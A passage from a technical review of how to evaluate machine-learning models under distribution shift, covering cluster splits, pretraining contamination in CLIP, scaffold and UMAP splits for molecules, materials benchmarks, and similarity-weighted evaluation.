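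The method works if the researcher removes only part of a cluster. Suppose cluster A makes up 90% of the training data and cluster B 10%, the test data contain equal amounts of each, and the model gets 5% of A and 30% of B wrong in both sets. Its error rises from 7.5% on the training distribution to 17.5% on the test distribution. The shared distribution is about 79% A and 21% B, so the method attributes 2.6 percentage points of the increase to hard but familiar inputs, none to a changed relation between inputs and labels, and 7.4 to rare inputs. But B's error could be 30% because its examples are hard or because the model trained on so few of them. The formula gives the same result in either case, so it cannot replace the comparison between $M$ and $C$.

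The result also depends on the features used to describe the inputs. Cai and colleagues compared two classifiers of satellite images, describing the inputs with each classifier's own features. For the classifier with ordinary training, they attributed nearly all of the accuracy drop to changed inputs. The other classifier was trained to make the features of the two periods hard to tell apart. Its total drop was about the same, but they attributed 5.3 of its 7.0 points to a changed relation between features and labels.

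Two later methods give more detail. *A hierarchical decomposition for explaining ML performance discrepancies* (Feng, Singh and colleagues, 2024) estimates how much individual variables contribute to the drop, with confidence intervals. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (Singh, Xia and colleagues, 2025) looks for the subgroups where performance drops most. Both methods suit tables with named columns, such as hospital records, better than images with unnamed attributes. *Realistic Evaluation of TabPFN v2 in Open Environments* (2025) applies DISDE to a pretrained model for tables, and *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?* (2026) applies it to language models that stand in for consumers in market research.

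*TRACE* (2026) comes closer to comparing $M$ with $C$, since it scores two models with different training data on one distribution. However, it gives an upper bound on the change in error rather than an exact division. *Separating Covariate Shift from Mechanism Change with Two Discriminators* (2026) warns that when a model has to extrapolate beyond its training inputs, its errors can be mistaken for a change in the relation between inputs and labels, even if that relation is the same everywhere.

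### Missing breeds or misleading sofas

The 15 points in the worked example show that training on the cluster helps, but not why. If the cluster contains mostly Persian cats on sofas, either the breed or the background could be responsible, and only a background effect would mean that $C$ relied on a nuisance attribute.

One way to check is to annotate a sample. Clusters are rarely pure, so some of the cats will be Persians away from sofas or tabbies on sofas. Suppose annotators record the breed and setting of 400 cats from the cluster, and $C$ classifies 70% of them correctly. Comparing its accuracy on those two groups then shows whether breed or setting explains the drop.

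| Group | Photographs | Accuracy if only the setting matters (%) | Accuracy if only the breed matters (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persians on sofas | 240 | 64 | 64 |
| Persians elsewhere | 60 | 88 | 64 |
| Tabbies on sofas | 60 | 64 | 88 |
| Tabbies elsewhere | 40 | 88 | 88 |

Both columns average 70%, so the overall score does not distinguish them. The 24-point difference between the two groups of 60 is about three standard errors, which is enough to be fairly confident. The researcher should also score $M$ on each group, in case sofas make cats harder to see. This check works only if someone has thought of sofas, and it fails if every Persian is on one.

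Editing the suspected attribute gives more direct evidence. The researcher can cut out a cat photographed on a sofa and paste it, unchanged, onto a garden background. Some tests, such as Waterbirds, change backgrounds this way. If $C$ now labels the cat correctly, either the new background or visible traces of the editing must have affected the prediction. The researcher should therefore also paste the cat onto a different sofa as a control. If accuracy rises just as much, the garden does not explain the improvement.

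Another option is to add a few held-out examples to the training data. Liu, Schwartz and Smith (2019) developed this check in *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning* for language tests designed to be difficult. They trained a model on an ordinary dataset, continued training on a few difficult examples, and then measured accuracy on fresh examples of both kinds. They distinguish three outcomes.

- If the model recovers on the difficult test and stays accurate on the ordinary one, the original training data probably lacked variety.
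- If neither score changes, this kind of model probably has a deeper weakness.
- If the ordinary score falls, the two datasets may conflict in some way, for example in their class shares.

Liu and colleagues saw all three outcomes in the tests they examined. One test added the words "and true is true" to the second sentence of every pair. Further training on 100 of these examples, equal to less than 0.03% of the original training data, closed more than 90% of the accuracy gap for one of the two models. Spelling errors remained difficult even after further training. On a test of numerical reasoning, 100 examples closed the whole gap but lowered accuracy on the ordinary data. Liu and colleagues doubt that the model had learned arithmetic, since three simple rules were enough to score over 80% on that test.

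For a cluster split, a quick recovery shows that the model can learn the held-out examples easily. It does not by itself establish reliance on a nuisance attribute, because a hundred Persians on sofas provide examples of both the breed and the setting. Choosing the added examples by attribute is more informative. For instance, a researcher could add tabbies on sofas to the training data and then test on Persians on sofas. If accuracy recovers, the missing setting was probably the problem. The problem was probably the missing breed if accuracy recovers only after adding Persians from other settings.

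Züfle and colleagues' check on independent posts shows whether a training set is adequate for ordinary data, but not why the held-out posts are difficult.

### Small drops and pretraining data

A small drop can also understate the effect of missing coverage. If $M$ scores 94 on the random test and 97 on the held-out cluster, the cluster is easier than average. A score of 91 for $C$ on that cluster then looks like a drop of only 3 points, but missing coverage lowered it by 6 points.

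Pretraining can hide a much larger accuracy drop. Researchers often fine-tune a model that was already trained on hundreds of millions of web images. Even if they remove sketches from the fine-tuning data, the pretraining data may have included millions of them. A high score on a held-out cluster of sketches therefore does not show that the model can handle an unfamiliar style.

CLIP was known for recognising objects in sketches and paintings much better than earlier models, which had trained mostly on photographs. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024; presented at ICLR 2025) tested how much of this ability came from sketches and paintings in CLIP's training data by controlling what CLIP trained on.

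The researchers started from LAION-400M, a collection of images and captions from the web, and removed near-duplicates to leave about 200 million. They sorted 19,000 of these, together with 12,000 images from common test sets, into natural images, renditions (such as sketches, paintings and graphics) and ambiguous cases. They trained classifiers on these labels to sort the whole collection, and kept only images for which the classifiers reached 98% precision on validation data. This left 57 million natural images and 16 million renditions. They also cleaned the test sets, several of which contained images of the wrong kind.

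They then trained CLIP from scratch on different sets of 57 million images. The table shows accuracy on the cleaned test sets.

| Training images | Natural test images (%) | Rendition test images (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Natural only | 39.7 | 17.8 |
| Natural, with 13 million replaced by renditions | 39.0 | 40.8 |
| Natural, with 16 million replaced by renditions | 38.6 | 42.1 |
| Random sample of the web collection | 37.0 | 39.6 |

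CLIP trained without renditions was less than half as accurate on renditions as CLIP trained on the random sample. It was slightly more accurate on natural images, so the natural training set was not worse in general. The ratio between the two accuracies stayed at about 0.4 on most rendition tests as the training sets grew from 4 million to 57 million images.

The model trained on the random sample shows no drop in accuracy from natural images to renditions, while the model trained on natural images drops by 22 points on the same tests. The two kinds of test set differ in difficulty, so neither figure measures only robustness, but the difference between the models is due to their training data.

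For a cluster split, checking that the held-out images themselves are absent from the pretraining data is not enough to rule this out. An earlier study deleted training images that closely resembled common test sets and found that CLIP still did well, but Mayilvahanan and colleagues found that at least 6.4% of the remaining images were renditions.

The experiment compares only natural images and renditions. CLIP's 17.8% accuracy is well above chance, so the result does not rule out some ability to generalise across styles. However, some of that accuracy may come from renditions that the classifiers missed, because at 98% precision about a million of the 57 million images would be wrongly included.

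Whether pretraining exposure is a problem depends on the purpose of the test. If users will send sketches to a classifier, it doesn't matter whether it learned to recognise them during pretraining or fine-tuning. But its accuracy on sketches doesn't show that it will be as accurate on a kind of image missing from both, such as scans from a new type of medical scanner.

If the pretraining data are unavailable, the researcher can test the pretrained model before fine-tuning. Teterwak and colleagues found that CLIP already scored 98.5% on the well-aligned images of the PACS collection, and no fine-tuning method they tested did better. High scores on those images are therefore weak evidence of what the models learned from the training sources. The match between an image and its correct caption predicted accuracy well, while similarity to the nearest pretraining image predicted it only loosely.

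### Splits made by the model under test

Pretraining causes another problem when the same network creates the clusters and serves as the backbone (the pretrained part) of the classifier under test. The clusters are then far apart in the features that the classifier uses, which may make the split especially hard for it. But if the network hardly represents the difference between two cameras, for example, the clusters will not separate their images, and the test will not show how a change of camera affects the classifier.

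Teterwak and colleagues divided the test images using the same CLIP network they then fine-tuned, because they wanted to know how far fine-tuning goes beyond what that network has already learned. This makes sense for comparing ways of fine-tuning one network, but it would be a poor basis for comparing CLIP with other networks, because the difficult images are those on which CLIP did badly.

The most detailed evidence on fairness comes from tests that select individual examples instead of clusters. In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) used each of 18 language models in turn to filter four sets of test questions. They trained many simple classifiers on a model's embeddings, removed the questions that most of the classifiers answered correctly, and repeated this on the remaining questions. They then scored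 all 18 models on each filtered test.

Stronger filtering models generally produced tests that were harder for all models. On MultiNLI, most models scored between 80% and 90% before filtering, but none scored above 45% on the questions selected with the strongest filtering model. Three problems make it doubtful that these tests rank models reliably.

- The order of the models changed with the choice of filtering model. Part of this is noise, because on the hardest tests nearly all scores lay between 35% and 45%, where a few questions can change the order.
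- Almost every model fell several places when the test came from its own embeddings, and none rose. The exceptions were the weakest models, which had no room to fall.
- Stronger filtering models selected more questions on which the five human annotators had disagreed. Some of these questions may be ambiguous or wrongly labelled, so the ranking can depend on the least reliable labels.

Phang and colleagues also examined questions that people wrote to fool a particular model. In two rounds of one such collection, most models scored at about chance, while the targeted model scored clearly below it.

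A cluster split should be less unfair than these tests, because it uses only the positions of the examples, not whether a model gets them right. However, Züfle and colleagues' models also did worse on their own splits than on one another's. Their encoders had been trained on the labels, which makes those splits more like the filtered tests. We found no comparable experiment with image encoders that had not been trained on the task.

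A researcher can reduce the problem by choosing an encoder from outside the comparison, or by making splits with several encoders and reporting each result. Phang and colleagues suggest combining several filtering models for the same reason, but note that this would not remove the disputed labels. Training a version of $M$ and $C$ for every candidate also helps, because it shows how much each candidate gains from seeing the cluster in training. For example, two candidates might both score 70 on the cluster when it is held out, but 85 and 78 when training covers it. Missing coverage then lowers the first candidate's score by 15 points and the second's by 8.

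## How well cluster splits predict performance under real shifts

Comparing $M$ with $C$ helps explain why accuracy falls on a held-out cluster. Many people who build such a test also want to predict how a classifier will do on data that nobody has collected yet. They may want to know how much accuracy will drop or which of several models will do best, and a test can predict one well but not the other. Suppose two models have the following accuracies after deployment.

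| Data | Model A (%) | Model B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Deployment | 80 | 75 |
| Cluster split X | 60 | 55 |
| Cluster split Y | 77 | 78 |

Split X overstates the drop in accuracy by 20 points, but the better model still scores higher on it. Scores on Split Y are within three points of both models' deployment accuracy, but the worse model scores higher. Split X is therefore more useful for choosing between the models, and Split Y is more useful to a hospital deciding whether either model is accurate enough to use. Napoli and White found that cluster splits closed about half the gap between random and ideal model selection, but this is evidence only about how well the splits rank models.

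### Accuracy-on-the-line and effective robustness

A cluster split can improve the choice of model only if it ranks models differently from a random split. On many standard benchmarks, real shifts hardly change the ranking at all. Models with higher in-distribution accuracy also tend to have higher out-of-distribution accuracy, a pattern called accuracy-on-the-line. The line appears after a transformation that stretches the scale near 0% and 100%. Let $\Phi^{-1}$ be the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution, which turns 50% into 0, 84.1% into 1 and 97.7% into 2. Models follow the pattern if

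$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{\text{out}})\approx\alpha+\beta\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{\text{in}})$$

for some constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$, with $\beta$ positive.

If $\alpha=-1$ and $\beta=1$, a model with 84.1% in-distribution accuracy should score 50% on the shifted data, and one with 97.7% should score 84.1%. When both models score exactly as predicted, their accuracy drops of 34.1 and 13.6 points make the second look much more robust only because its in-distribution accuracy is higher. Effective robustness corrects for this by subtracting the predicted shifted accuracy from the measured one. It is zero for both of these models and 10 points for a model that scores 84.1% in distribution and 60% on the shifted data.

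If the models lie close to such a line, a random split is enough to rank them. Estimating the size of the drop still requires a shifted test to locate the line.

### Rankings under scaffold and cluster splits

Chemists have compared far more splitting methods than image researchers have, because they often use models to predict the properties of molecules that nobody has made. However, most splits in chemistry and materials science use fixed descriptors instead of learned embeddings. A common descriptor for molecules is the fingerprint, a list of zeros and ones that records which small groups of atoms a molecule contains, using rules that chemists wrote. Most of these splits also don't cluster each class separately. Results from these splits therefore apply to cluster splits of embeddings only by analogy.

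The usual alternative to a random split in chemistry is a scaffold split, which keeps molecules with the same scaffold (their rings and the chains linking them) on the same side of the split. *Evaluating Machine Learning Models for Molecular Property Prediction* (Fooladi, Vu and colleagues, 2025) compared ten ways of splitting molecules, including two versions of the scaffold split. Other methods held out the heaviest, lightest or most fat-soluble molecules, or used clusters of similar fingerprints. One cluster split compressed each fingerprint to two numbers with UMAP, clustered the results and held out a fifth of the data.

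One study tested 14 models on eight datasets of roughly 5,000 to 13,000 molecules, each with a yes-or-no question such as whether a molecule causes mutations. Three models were classical methods, such as random forests, and 11 were graph neural networks, which treat a molecule as atoms joined by bonds. Scaffold splits were not much harder than random ones, and the UMAP split was the hardest. The correlation between in-distribution and shifted performance was about 0.9 for scaffold splits but only about 0.4 for cluster splits.

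Scaffold splits also change rankings little on other datasets. *Budget-Sensitive Discovery Scoring* (2026) ranks strategies for choosing which molecules to test against HIV. Its baseline model's AUROC fell from 0.854 on a random split to 0.832 on a scaffold split, but the strategies ranked almost the same on both splits (Kendall correlation 0.964).

The size of the drop is less consistent. *Feature Space Selection and Heterogeneous Effect Estimation for Blood-Brain Barrier Permeability* (2026) reports that its best model had an average AUROC of 0.959 over 200 scaffold splits, compared with 0.972 on random splits. *When Three-Dimensional Conformer Ensembles Improve Molecular Property Prediction Beyond Two-Dimensional Fingerprints* (2026) reports that scaffold splits raised a fingerprint model's error by 4%, 38% and 83% on three datasets. Despite these increases, the three sets of input features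 it compared still ranked in the same order under both splits on every dataset, although some of the gaps were too small to be reliable.

### New information or noise

The correlation of 0.4 for cluster splits may arise because these splits reveal real differences between models that a random split hides, or because scores on these splits vary so much by chance that they would correlate weakly with anything.

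A standard formula shows how much noise the second explanation requires. If $r$ is the correlation without noise, and $\rho_{\text{in}}$ and $\rho_{\text{out}}$ are the shares of the variation between models that would persist if someone repeated each test, the observed correlation is

$$r_{\text{observed}}=r\sqrt{\rho_{\text{in}}\,\rho_{\text{out}}}.$$

If the noise-free correlation is 0.9, as for scaffold splits, and the in-distribution scores are almost free of noise, an observed correlation of 0.4 would require $\rho_{\text{out}}=(0.4/0.9)^2$, or about 0.2. Four-fifths of the variance between models' scores on the cluster splits would then have to be noise. That is a large share, but the models may differ only slightly in their true performance, in which case even a little noise would account for much of the variance.

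Correlations computed from few models are also imprecise. For 14 models on a single dataset, a correlation of 0.4 has a 95% confidence interval from about −0.17 to 0.77, and a correlation of 0.9 has one from about 0.71 to 0.97. These intervals are too narrow because they assume the models are independent, but four of the 14 are versions of one network with different pretraining. The contrast between scaffold and cluster splits is more convincing because it holds across eight datasets.

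To distinguish the explanations, a researcher could split the held-out clusters into two halves, train each model twice, and score one copy on each half. If the models' scores on the two halves correlated at about 0.2, noise would be a sufficient explanation. A correlation of 0.8 would mean that the clusters produce their own consistent ranking of the models.

In at least one case, a hard split revealed a difference between models that was too large to be noise. In *Beyond Scaffold Splits*, Zheng, Guo and colleagues (2026) compared a simple neural network with a graph network at predicting which molecules pass from the blood into the brain. On a scaffold split, the two had nearly the same AUROC (0.879 and 0.888). They also tested both on what they call the frontier split, which holds out the molecules in the most remote and sparsely populated regions of a space of physical and chemical properties.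 There, the simple network's AUROC was 0.409 and the graph network's was 0.659, with a standard deviation of 0.093 across training runs.

The simple network's score is below the 0.5 expected by chance. The most remote frontier molecules were the least likely to reach the brain, but the network ranked them as the most likely to, an error that a scaffold split would not have exposed. When Zheng and colleagues compared only similarly remote molecules, the network did slightly better than chance (0.563).

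A cluster split can rank models reliably or expose a striking failure without predicting how the models will rank in deployment. It may measure a real property of the models that doesn't affect their performance on users' data. To test whether the split predicts the deployment ranking, researchers need scores for the same models on a third dataset that comes from an actual deployment.

### Subsets where better models do worse

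A real shift that preserves the overall ranking of models may still change their ranking on some kinds of examples. Suppose models A and B have 90% and 80% in-distribution accuracy, and 30 of 100 shifted test photographs come from an infrared camera.

| Photographs | A, number correct | B, number correct |
|---|---|---|
| 70 ordinary | 68 | 52 |
| 30 infrared | 12 | 18 |
| All 100 | 80 | 70 |

Model A is better overall, as expected from its in-distribution accuracy, but B is 20 points more accurate on the infrared photographs. A may have learned to rely on daylight colours, which helps on most photographs but causes errors on the rest.

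Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, searched real benchmarks for such subsets. They trained between 710 and 4,200 models per dataset and recorded which shifted test examples each model classified correctly. Their method, OODSelect, looks for a subset of a given size on which the correlation between in-distribution and shifted accuracy is as low as possible. It first gives each example a weight between 0 and 1, then adjusts the weights by gradient descent.

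Because the search had so much freedom to choose examples, it could find a negative correlation that exists only for the models it used. Salaudeen and colleagues therefore measured the final correlation on other models. They also repeated the test with different families of networks, which changed the strength of the correlations but not the conclusions. For each benchmark, the table shows the largest subset they found with a correlation of about −0.3 or lower.

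| Benchmark | Shifted test examples | Largest subset | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays from a new source | 71,433 | 55,000 | 77% |
| Online comments, by demographic group | 52,823 | 25,000 | 47% |
| Tumour images, hospital 5 | 146,722 | 60,000 | 41% |
| VLCS photographs | 2,656 | 800 | 30% |
| Tumour images, hospital 4 | 129,838 | 35,000 | 27% |
| Terra Incognita wildlife photographs | 6,122 | 1,500 | 25% |
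| PACS sketches | 3,929 | 250 | 6% |

On the X-rays, the correlation was 0.86 for the full test set and −0.60 for the subset of 55,000. The share of X-rays with no finding was almost the same in both (38% and 39%), so a change in class shares probably doesn't explain the difference.

The selected examples differed from the hardest ones. When Salaudeen and colleagues instead chose the examples that models misclassified most often, the correlation was close to zero. This is expected, because an image that almost every model misclassifies, for example because its label is wrong, cannot be used to tell good models from bad ones. A negative correlation requires examples on which weaker models succeed and stronger ones fail. A spurious feature that improves in-distribution accuracy would produce this pattern, so the hardest examples are not necessarily the ones that show reliance on such a feature.

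Systematic labelling errors could also produce a negative correlation, so such a correlation is not conclusive evidence that models rely on spurious features. If one hospital labelled a condition differently from the others, the models that had best learned the usual definition would lose the most points on that hospital's data.

Salaudeen and colleagues also tried selecting the test examples furthest from the training data in CLIP's embedding space. This is one of the few results in this section that use learned embeddings. The correlations were often positive, sometimes more strongly than for randomly chosen examples, and the method consistently missed the subsets that OODSelect had found, so distance from the training data was a poor guide to the examples on which better models do worse.

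This result weakens the case for using cluster splits to detect reliance on spurious features, but the experiment did not test cluster splits directly. It used individual images selected from an already shifted test set and left the training set unchanged. A cluster split removes a whole group of similar examples from training, which could change what the models learn.

### Realism and pessimism in drug discovery

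Researchers in chemistry have long disagreed about whether the drop in performance on a cluster split is realistic in size. In *UMAP-based clustering split for rigorous evaluation of AI models for virtual screening*, Guo, Hernandez-Hernandez and Ballester (2025) argue that the usual splits are too easy. Two scaffolds can differ by a single atom, so a scaffold split often leaves molecules in the training set that are very similar to the test molecules. But drug developers may use a model to search libraries of a billion or more compounds, most of them unlike anything in the training data.

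Guo and colleagues trained 8,400 models on measurements of how strongly 33,118 molecules slow the growth of 60 cancer cell lines. They used four types of model and four kinds of split. The UMAP split was the hardest, followed by Butina clustering, which groups molecules whose fingerprint similarity exceeds a threshold. The scaffold split was third, and only slightly harder than the random split.

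They call a split realistic if its test molecules differ from the training molecules about as much as molecules in a large library do, and they recommend the UMAP split as the most realistic of the four. They measure similarity with the Tanimoto coefficient, the number of features two fingerprints share divided by the number that appear in either. Two molecules with 40 and 50 features, 30 of them in common, have a similarity of 30/60, or 0.5. Matching these distances is a reasonable aim, but it does not establish that accuracy will fall as much on the split as it would on the library. Checking this would require testing molecules from the library in a laboratory and comparing the results with the models' predictions.

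Robert Sheridan compared several kinds of split with real predictions for new compounds and found that random splits were too optimistic and holding out whole chemical classes was too pessimistic. Time splits, in which a model trains on earlier measurements and predicts later ones, came closest to the accuracy of the real predictions (discussed in Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026, *A Systematic Survey and Benchmark of Deep Learning for Molecular Property Prediction*). A likely reason is that chemists often create new compounds by modifying old ones, so the next compound usually has close relatives in the training data.

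Li and colleagues also report two objections by Pat Walters to UMAP splits. Compressing a fingerprint to two dimensions can distort the distances between molecules, and the resulting clusters can differ greatly in size. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that information may be lost, but cite earlier work in which UMAP separated clusters better than other methods did. Better separation makes a split harder, but not necessarily more realistic. Guo and colleagues' own clusters were also uneven, so for a comparison on one cell line they had to pick the cluster closest in size to the other test sets. For the main results, they held out each of the seven clusters in turn.

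The conclusions of Sheridan and of Guo and colleagues are compatible if they apply to different uses. A company refining a known family of drugs will mostly need predictions for similar molecules, so a cluster split will overstate its model's errors. A company searching a huge library for something new will need predictions for unfamiliar molecules, so a random or scaffold split will probably understate them.

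In text, even splits designed to be difficult can underestimate a model's error under real shifts, so cluster splits are not always too pessimistic. *We Need to Talk About Random Splits* (Søgaard, Ebert et al., 2021) compared random and adversarial splits of language datasets with newly collected text from the same domain. The adversarial splits made the training and test texts as different as possible, yet models often made more errors on the new text. Splitting a dataset only rearranges the variation it already contains, while new text can bring in words, topics and labelling habits that the dataset lacks.

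Different hard splits of the same data also give very different drops in performance. Zheng and colleagues compared their frontier split with two published methods, Lo-Hi and DataSAIL, which both limit similarity between training and test molecules. The table shows the simple network's AUROC on the three tasks for which they report all four splits.

| Property to predict | Scaffold | Frontier | Lo-Hi | DataSAIL |
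|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passage into the brain | 0.879 | 0.409 | 0.695 | 0.618 |
| Absorption by the intestine | 0.717 | 0.538 | 0.691 | 0.412 |
| Liver injury | 0.811 | 0.584 | 0.760 | 0.682 |

For predicting whether molecules enter the brain, the drop from the scaffold-split score ranges from 0.18 to 0.47 across splits. These figures cannot all be good estimates of the drop in one deployment. The hardest split also changes from task to task.

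Part of the disagreement arises because there are many ways to measure a molecule's novelty. When Zheng and colleagues ranked the frontier molecules by novelty, the ranking based on fingerprints had an average correlation of only 0.198 with the ranking based on physical and chemical properties. Two image encoders could likewise produce different novelty rankings for the same photographs.

The frontier split also changed the class shares, even though it does not use labels. About 86% of the training molecules passed into the brain, compared with 48% of the frontier test molecules. AUROC does not depend directly on class shares, but accuracy does, so a split like this needs class quotas if the researcher wants to report an accuracy drop.

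### A check against drug approval dates

Shen, Zhou and colleagues (2024) compared cluster splits with a real shift over time. Their benchmark, DDI-Ben, tests whether models can predict how a new drug will interact with known ones. The usual datasets do not record when regulators approved each drug, so researchers have normally chosen the "new" drugs at random. Shen and colleagues instead link any two drugs whose fingerprint similarity exceeds a threshold, treat each connected group as a cluster, and assign each whole cluster to either the known drugs or the new ones.

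New drugs may form clusters. Shen and colleagues collected approximate approval dates for some of the drugs and found groups of similar ones from the same period, such as the hepatitis C drugs of the 2010s, which all block the same viral protein.

They then used the dates to check eight ways of splitting the drugs. For a threshold year $y_t$, a perfect split would put every drug approved earlier on the known side and every later one on the new side. Each drug on the wrong side adds a penalty equal to the number of years between its approval and $y_t$. If $P_i$ is the total penalty of split $i$, its consistency index is

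$$C_i=\frac{\max_j P_j}{P_i}.$$

Suppose the threshold is 2000 and a split misplaces three drugs, approved in 1990, 1998 and 2010. Its penalty is 10 + 2 + 10 = 22. If the worst of the eight splits has a penalty of 66, the first split's index is 66 / 22 = 3. The worst split always has an index of 1.

The cluster split had the highest index at every threshold year, and Shen and colleagues report that its lead was statistically significant. But the index is relative, so even the best split could misplace many drugs. The index also depends only on which side of the split each drug falls on, so a split could match the dates well and still produce an accuracy drop much larger or smaller than the real one.

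It is also unclear why the cluster split won, because the procedure assigns clusters to the two sides at random and does not use the dates. Suppose every drug has a 25% chance of landing on the new side. An old drug is then misplaced 25% of the time and a recent drug 75% of the time, whether drugs are assigned individually or in clusters. The average penalty over many draws should therefore be the same as for a random split.

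One possible explanation is that the largest cluster fits only on the known side, which would leave the new side mostly with drugs that have few relatives and may tend to be more recent. The index itself could also favour cluster splits. Moving whole clusters makes the penalty vary more between draws, and because the index divides by the penalty, more variation raises its average. For example, if the worst penalty is 150, penalties of 50 and 150 give an average index of 2, while two penalties of 100 give 1.5, even though the average penalty is the same. Reporting the raw penalties from many draws would show which explanation is right.

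### Leave-one-cluster-out tests on materials

Materials scientists often hold out one cluster at a time, train on the rest and average the results. *Benchmarking GNNs for OOD Materials Property Prediction with Uncertainty Quantification* (Tan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) used this and several other methods to build 1,375 tests of 12 graph networks, which predict properties such as stiffness from a crystal's structure. No network was best on every kind of test.

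For most of their leave-one-cluster-out tests, Tan and colleagues made 50 clusters from a fixed description of each crystal. They also introduced a version based on the arrangement of neighbouring atoms. For five of their six datasets, they chose the number of clusters in this version, between 5 and 40, to maximise the models' errors. This makes the test demanding, but it also makes the average error a poor estimate of the typical error, as does Züfle and colleagues' search for the hardest split.

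Without such a search, holding out clusters may hardly raise the error. *MOOD* (Yu, Pasarkar and Dieng, 2026), a materials benchmark, runs three kinds of cluster test on two properties. The sparse tests hold out small groups of materials with either unusual structures or unusual values of the property. The table shows the mean absolute error.

| Property | Held-out materials | In-distribution error | Held-out error |
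|---|---|---|---|
| Refractive index | Each cluster in turn | 0.429 | 0.408 |
| Refractive index | Unusual structures | 0.469 | 0.537 |
| Refractive index | Unusual property values | 0.463 | 0.685 |
| Shear modulus (log scale) | Each cluster in turn | 0.089 | 0.089 |
| Shear modulus (log scale) | Unusual structures | 0.090 | 0.091 |
| Shear modulus (log scale) | Unusual property values | 0.090 | 0.081 |

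Holding out each cluster in turn did not raise the average error for either property. With 50 clusters, each contains about 2% of the data on average, so the training set probably still includes similar materials from neighbouring clusters. Easy clusters may also offset hard ones in the average. Yu and colleagues cite an earlier benchmark by Omee and colleagues in which some structure-based splits raised errors as much as fivefold, so the measured drop in performance is inconsistent even within this one family of tests.

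The main part of *MOOD* uses rules instead of clusters. Each of its 15 rules divides a dataset by composition or crystal structure, for example into materials with and without oxygen, and the smaller group becomes the test set. Yu and colleagues trained four networks on up to five properties for each rule, which gave 264 combinations. The error was higher on the held-out group in only 153 of them, or 58%. On refractive index, one network's error tripled on compounds containing halogens, such as chlorine, but fell by 30% on hexagonal crystals.

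In several cases, held-out groups of highly symmetric crystals were closer to the training average than a random sample of the training data was. Yu and colleagues explain that such crystals lie near the centre of the training distribution. A splitting rule that seems to create a shift can therefore produce a test set that resembles the training data.

Their distance measure compares only average chemical composition, so it does not capture symmetry, which the rule uses to select crystals. Holding out highly symmetric crystals still raised two networks' error in predicting refractive index by more than a quarter, so being close to the training data by one measure does not guarantee a small drop in performance.

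To check how far a cluster split shifts the data, a researcher can compare the training set's distance from the held-out clusters with its distance from random samples of the same size. Held-out k-means clusters will nearly always be further away in the embeddings used to make them, so repeating the measurement with a second encoder is a stricter check. If the clusters are then about as close to the training set as the random samples are, the shift may exist mainly in the first encoder's features.

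### Weighting a test by similarity to deployment data

How far a test set should be from the training data depends on how far away the deployment data are. *A New Framework for Evaluating Model Out-of-Distribution Generalisation for the Biochemical Domain* (Fernández-Díaz, Hoang and colleagues, 2025) therefore tests models at many distances and weights the results to match the deployment. The method needs a sample of the deployment data but no labels for it.

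1. Choose a similarity threshold. Link all training examples that are more similar than this, and put the smallest connected groups in the test set until it is large enough. No test example is then more similar to the training side than the threshold allows.
2. Train the model on the remaining data and measure its performance on the test set. Repeat this for a range of thresholds to get a curve of performance against similarity.
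3. For each example in the deployment sample, find its similarity to the closest example in the labelled data. Calculate the share $w_t$ of the sample that falls nearest to each threshold $t$.
4. Average the curve using these shares as weights:

$$\text{AU-GOOD}=\sum_t w_t\,P(t),$$

where $P(t)$ is the model's performance at threshold $t$.

Take a model A that depends heavily on similar training examples and a model B that does not.

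| Similarity to training data | Accuracy of A (%) | Accuracy of B (%) | Share of library 1 (%) | Share of library 2 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 50 | 65 | 60 | 10 |
| Medium | 70 | 70 | 30 | 30 |
| High | 90 | 75 | 10 | 60 |

For library 1, which is mostly unfamiliar, model A has a weighted accuracy of 60% and model B has 67.5%. For library 2, A has 80% and B has 72.5%. Both the expected accuracy and the better model depend on the library, even though the models and their test scores stay the same. Evaluating the models for a third library would require only a new set of weights.

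Fernández-Díaz and colleagues applied this to models that predict whether a molecule causes mutations, using a library of known drugs as the deployment sample. A nearest-neighbour model, which copies the labels of the most similar training molecules, did comparatively badly on molecules with low similarity to the training data. It still ranked second of four overall, because most of the drugs were similar to training molecules. A single hard cluster split would have made it look like a much worse choice for this library.

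The method works only if performance rises with similarity, and whether it does depends on how the researcher measures similarity. Fernández-Díaz and colleagues tried fingerprints, physical and chemical descriptors, and embeddings from two language models trained on molecules. No measure was best for all six of their datasets. Learned embeddings were best for two, both about how easily molecules pass through membranes. The rank correlation between similarity threshold and performance was 0.76 for one of these but only 0.13 for the other, so they left the second out of the comparison of models. That dataset had only 295 negative examples, and most of the splits put about two-thirds of them in the test set.

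A researcher could use the same approach for images by measuring distances between embeddings. Given some unlabelled photographs from users, the researcher can measure how far each one is from the training data, build cluster splits at several distances, and weight the accuracy on each split by the share of photographs at that distance. This assumes that a model is equally accurate on any two groups of images at the same distance, whatever makes them different. A cat on snow and a dog mislabelled as a cat could be equally far from the training cats, but only the first tests whether the classifier works on a new background.

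Fernández-Díaz and colleagues acknowledge that they had no labelled deployment data to check their estimates against. Datasets with known domains, such as the tumour images from five hospitals, would allow this check. A researcher could hide the hospital labels, estimate each model's accuracy at a new hospital from cluster splits and a sample of unlabelled images, and compare the estimates with the measured accuracies. Researchers could then use the average error across many models to assess how well the method predicts the size of the accuracy drop, and the rank correlation to assess how well it ranks the models.
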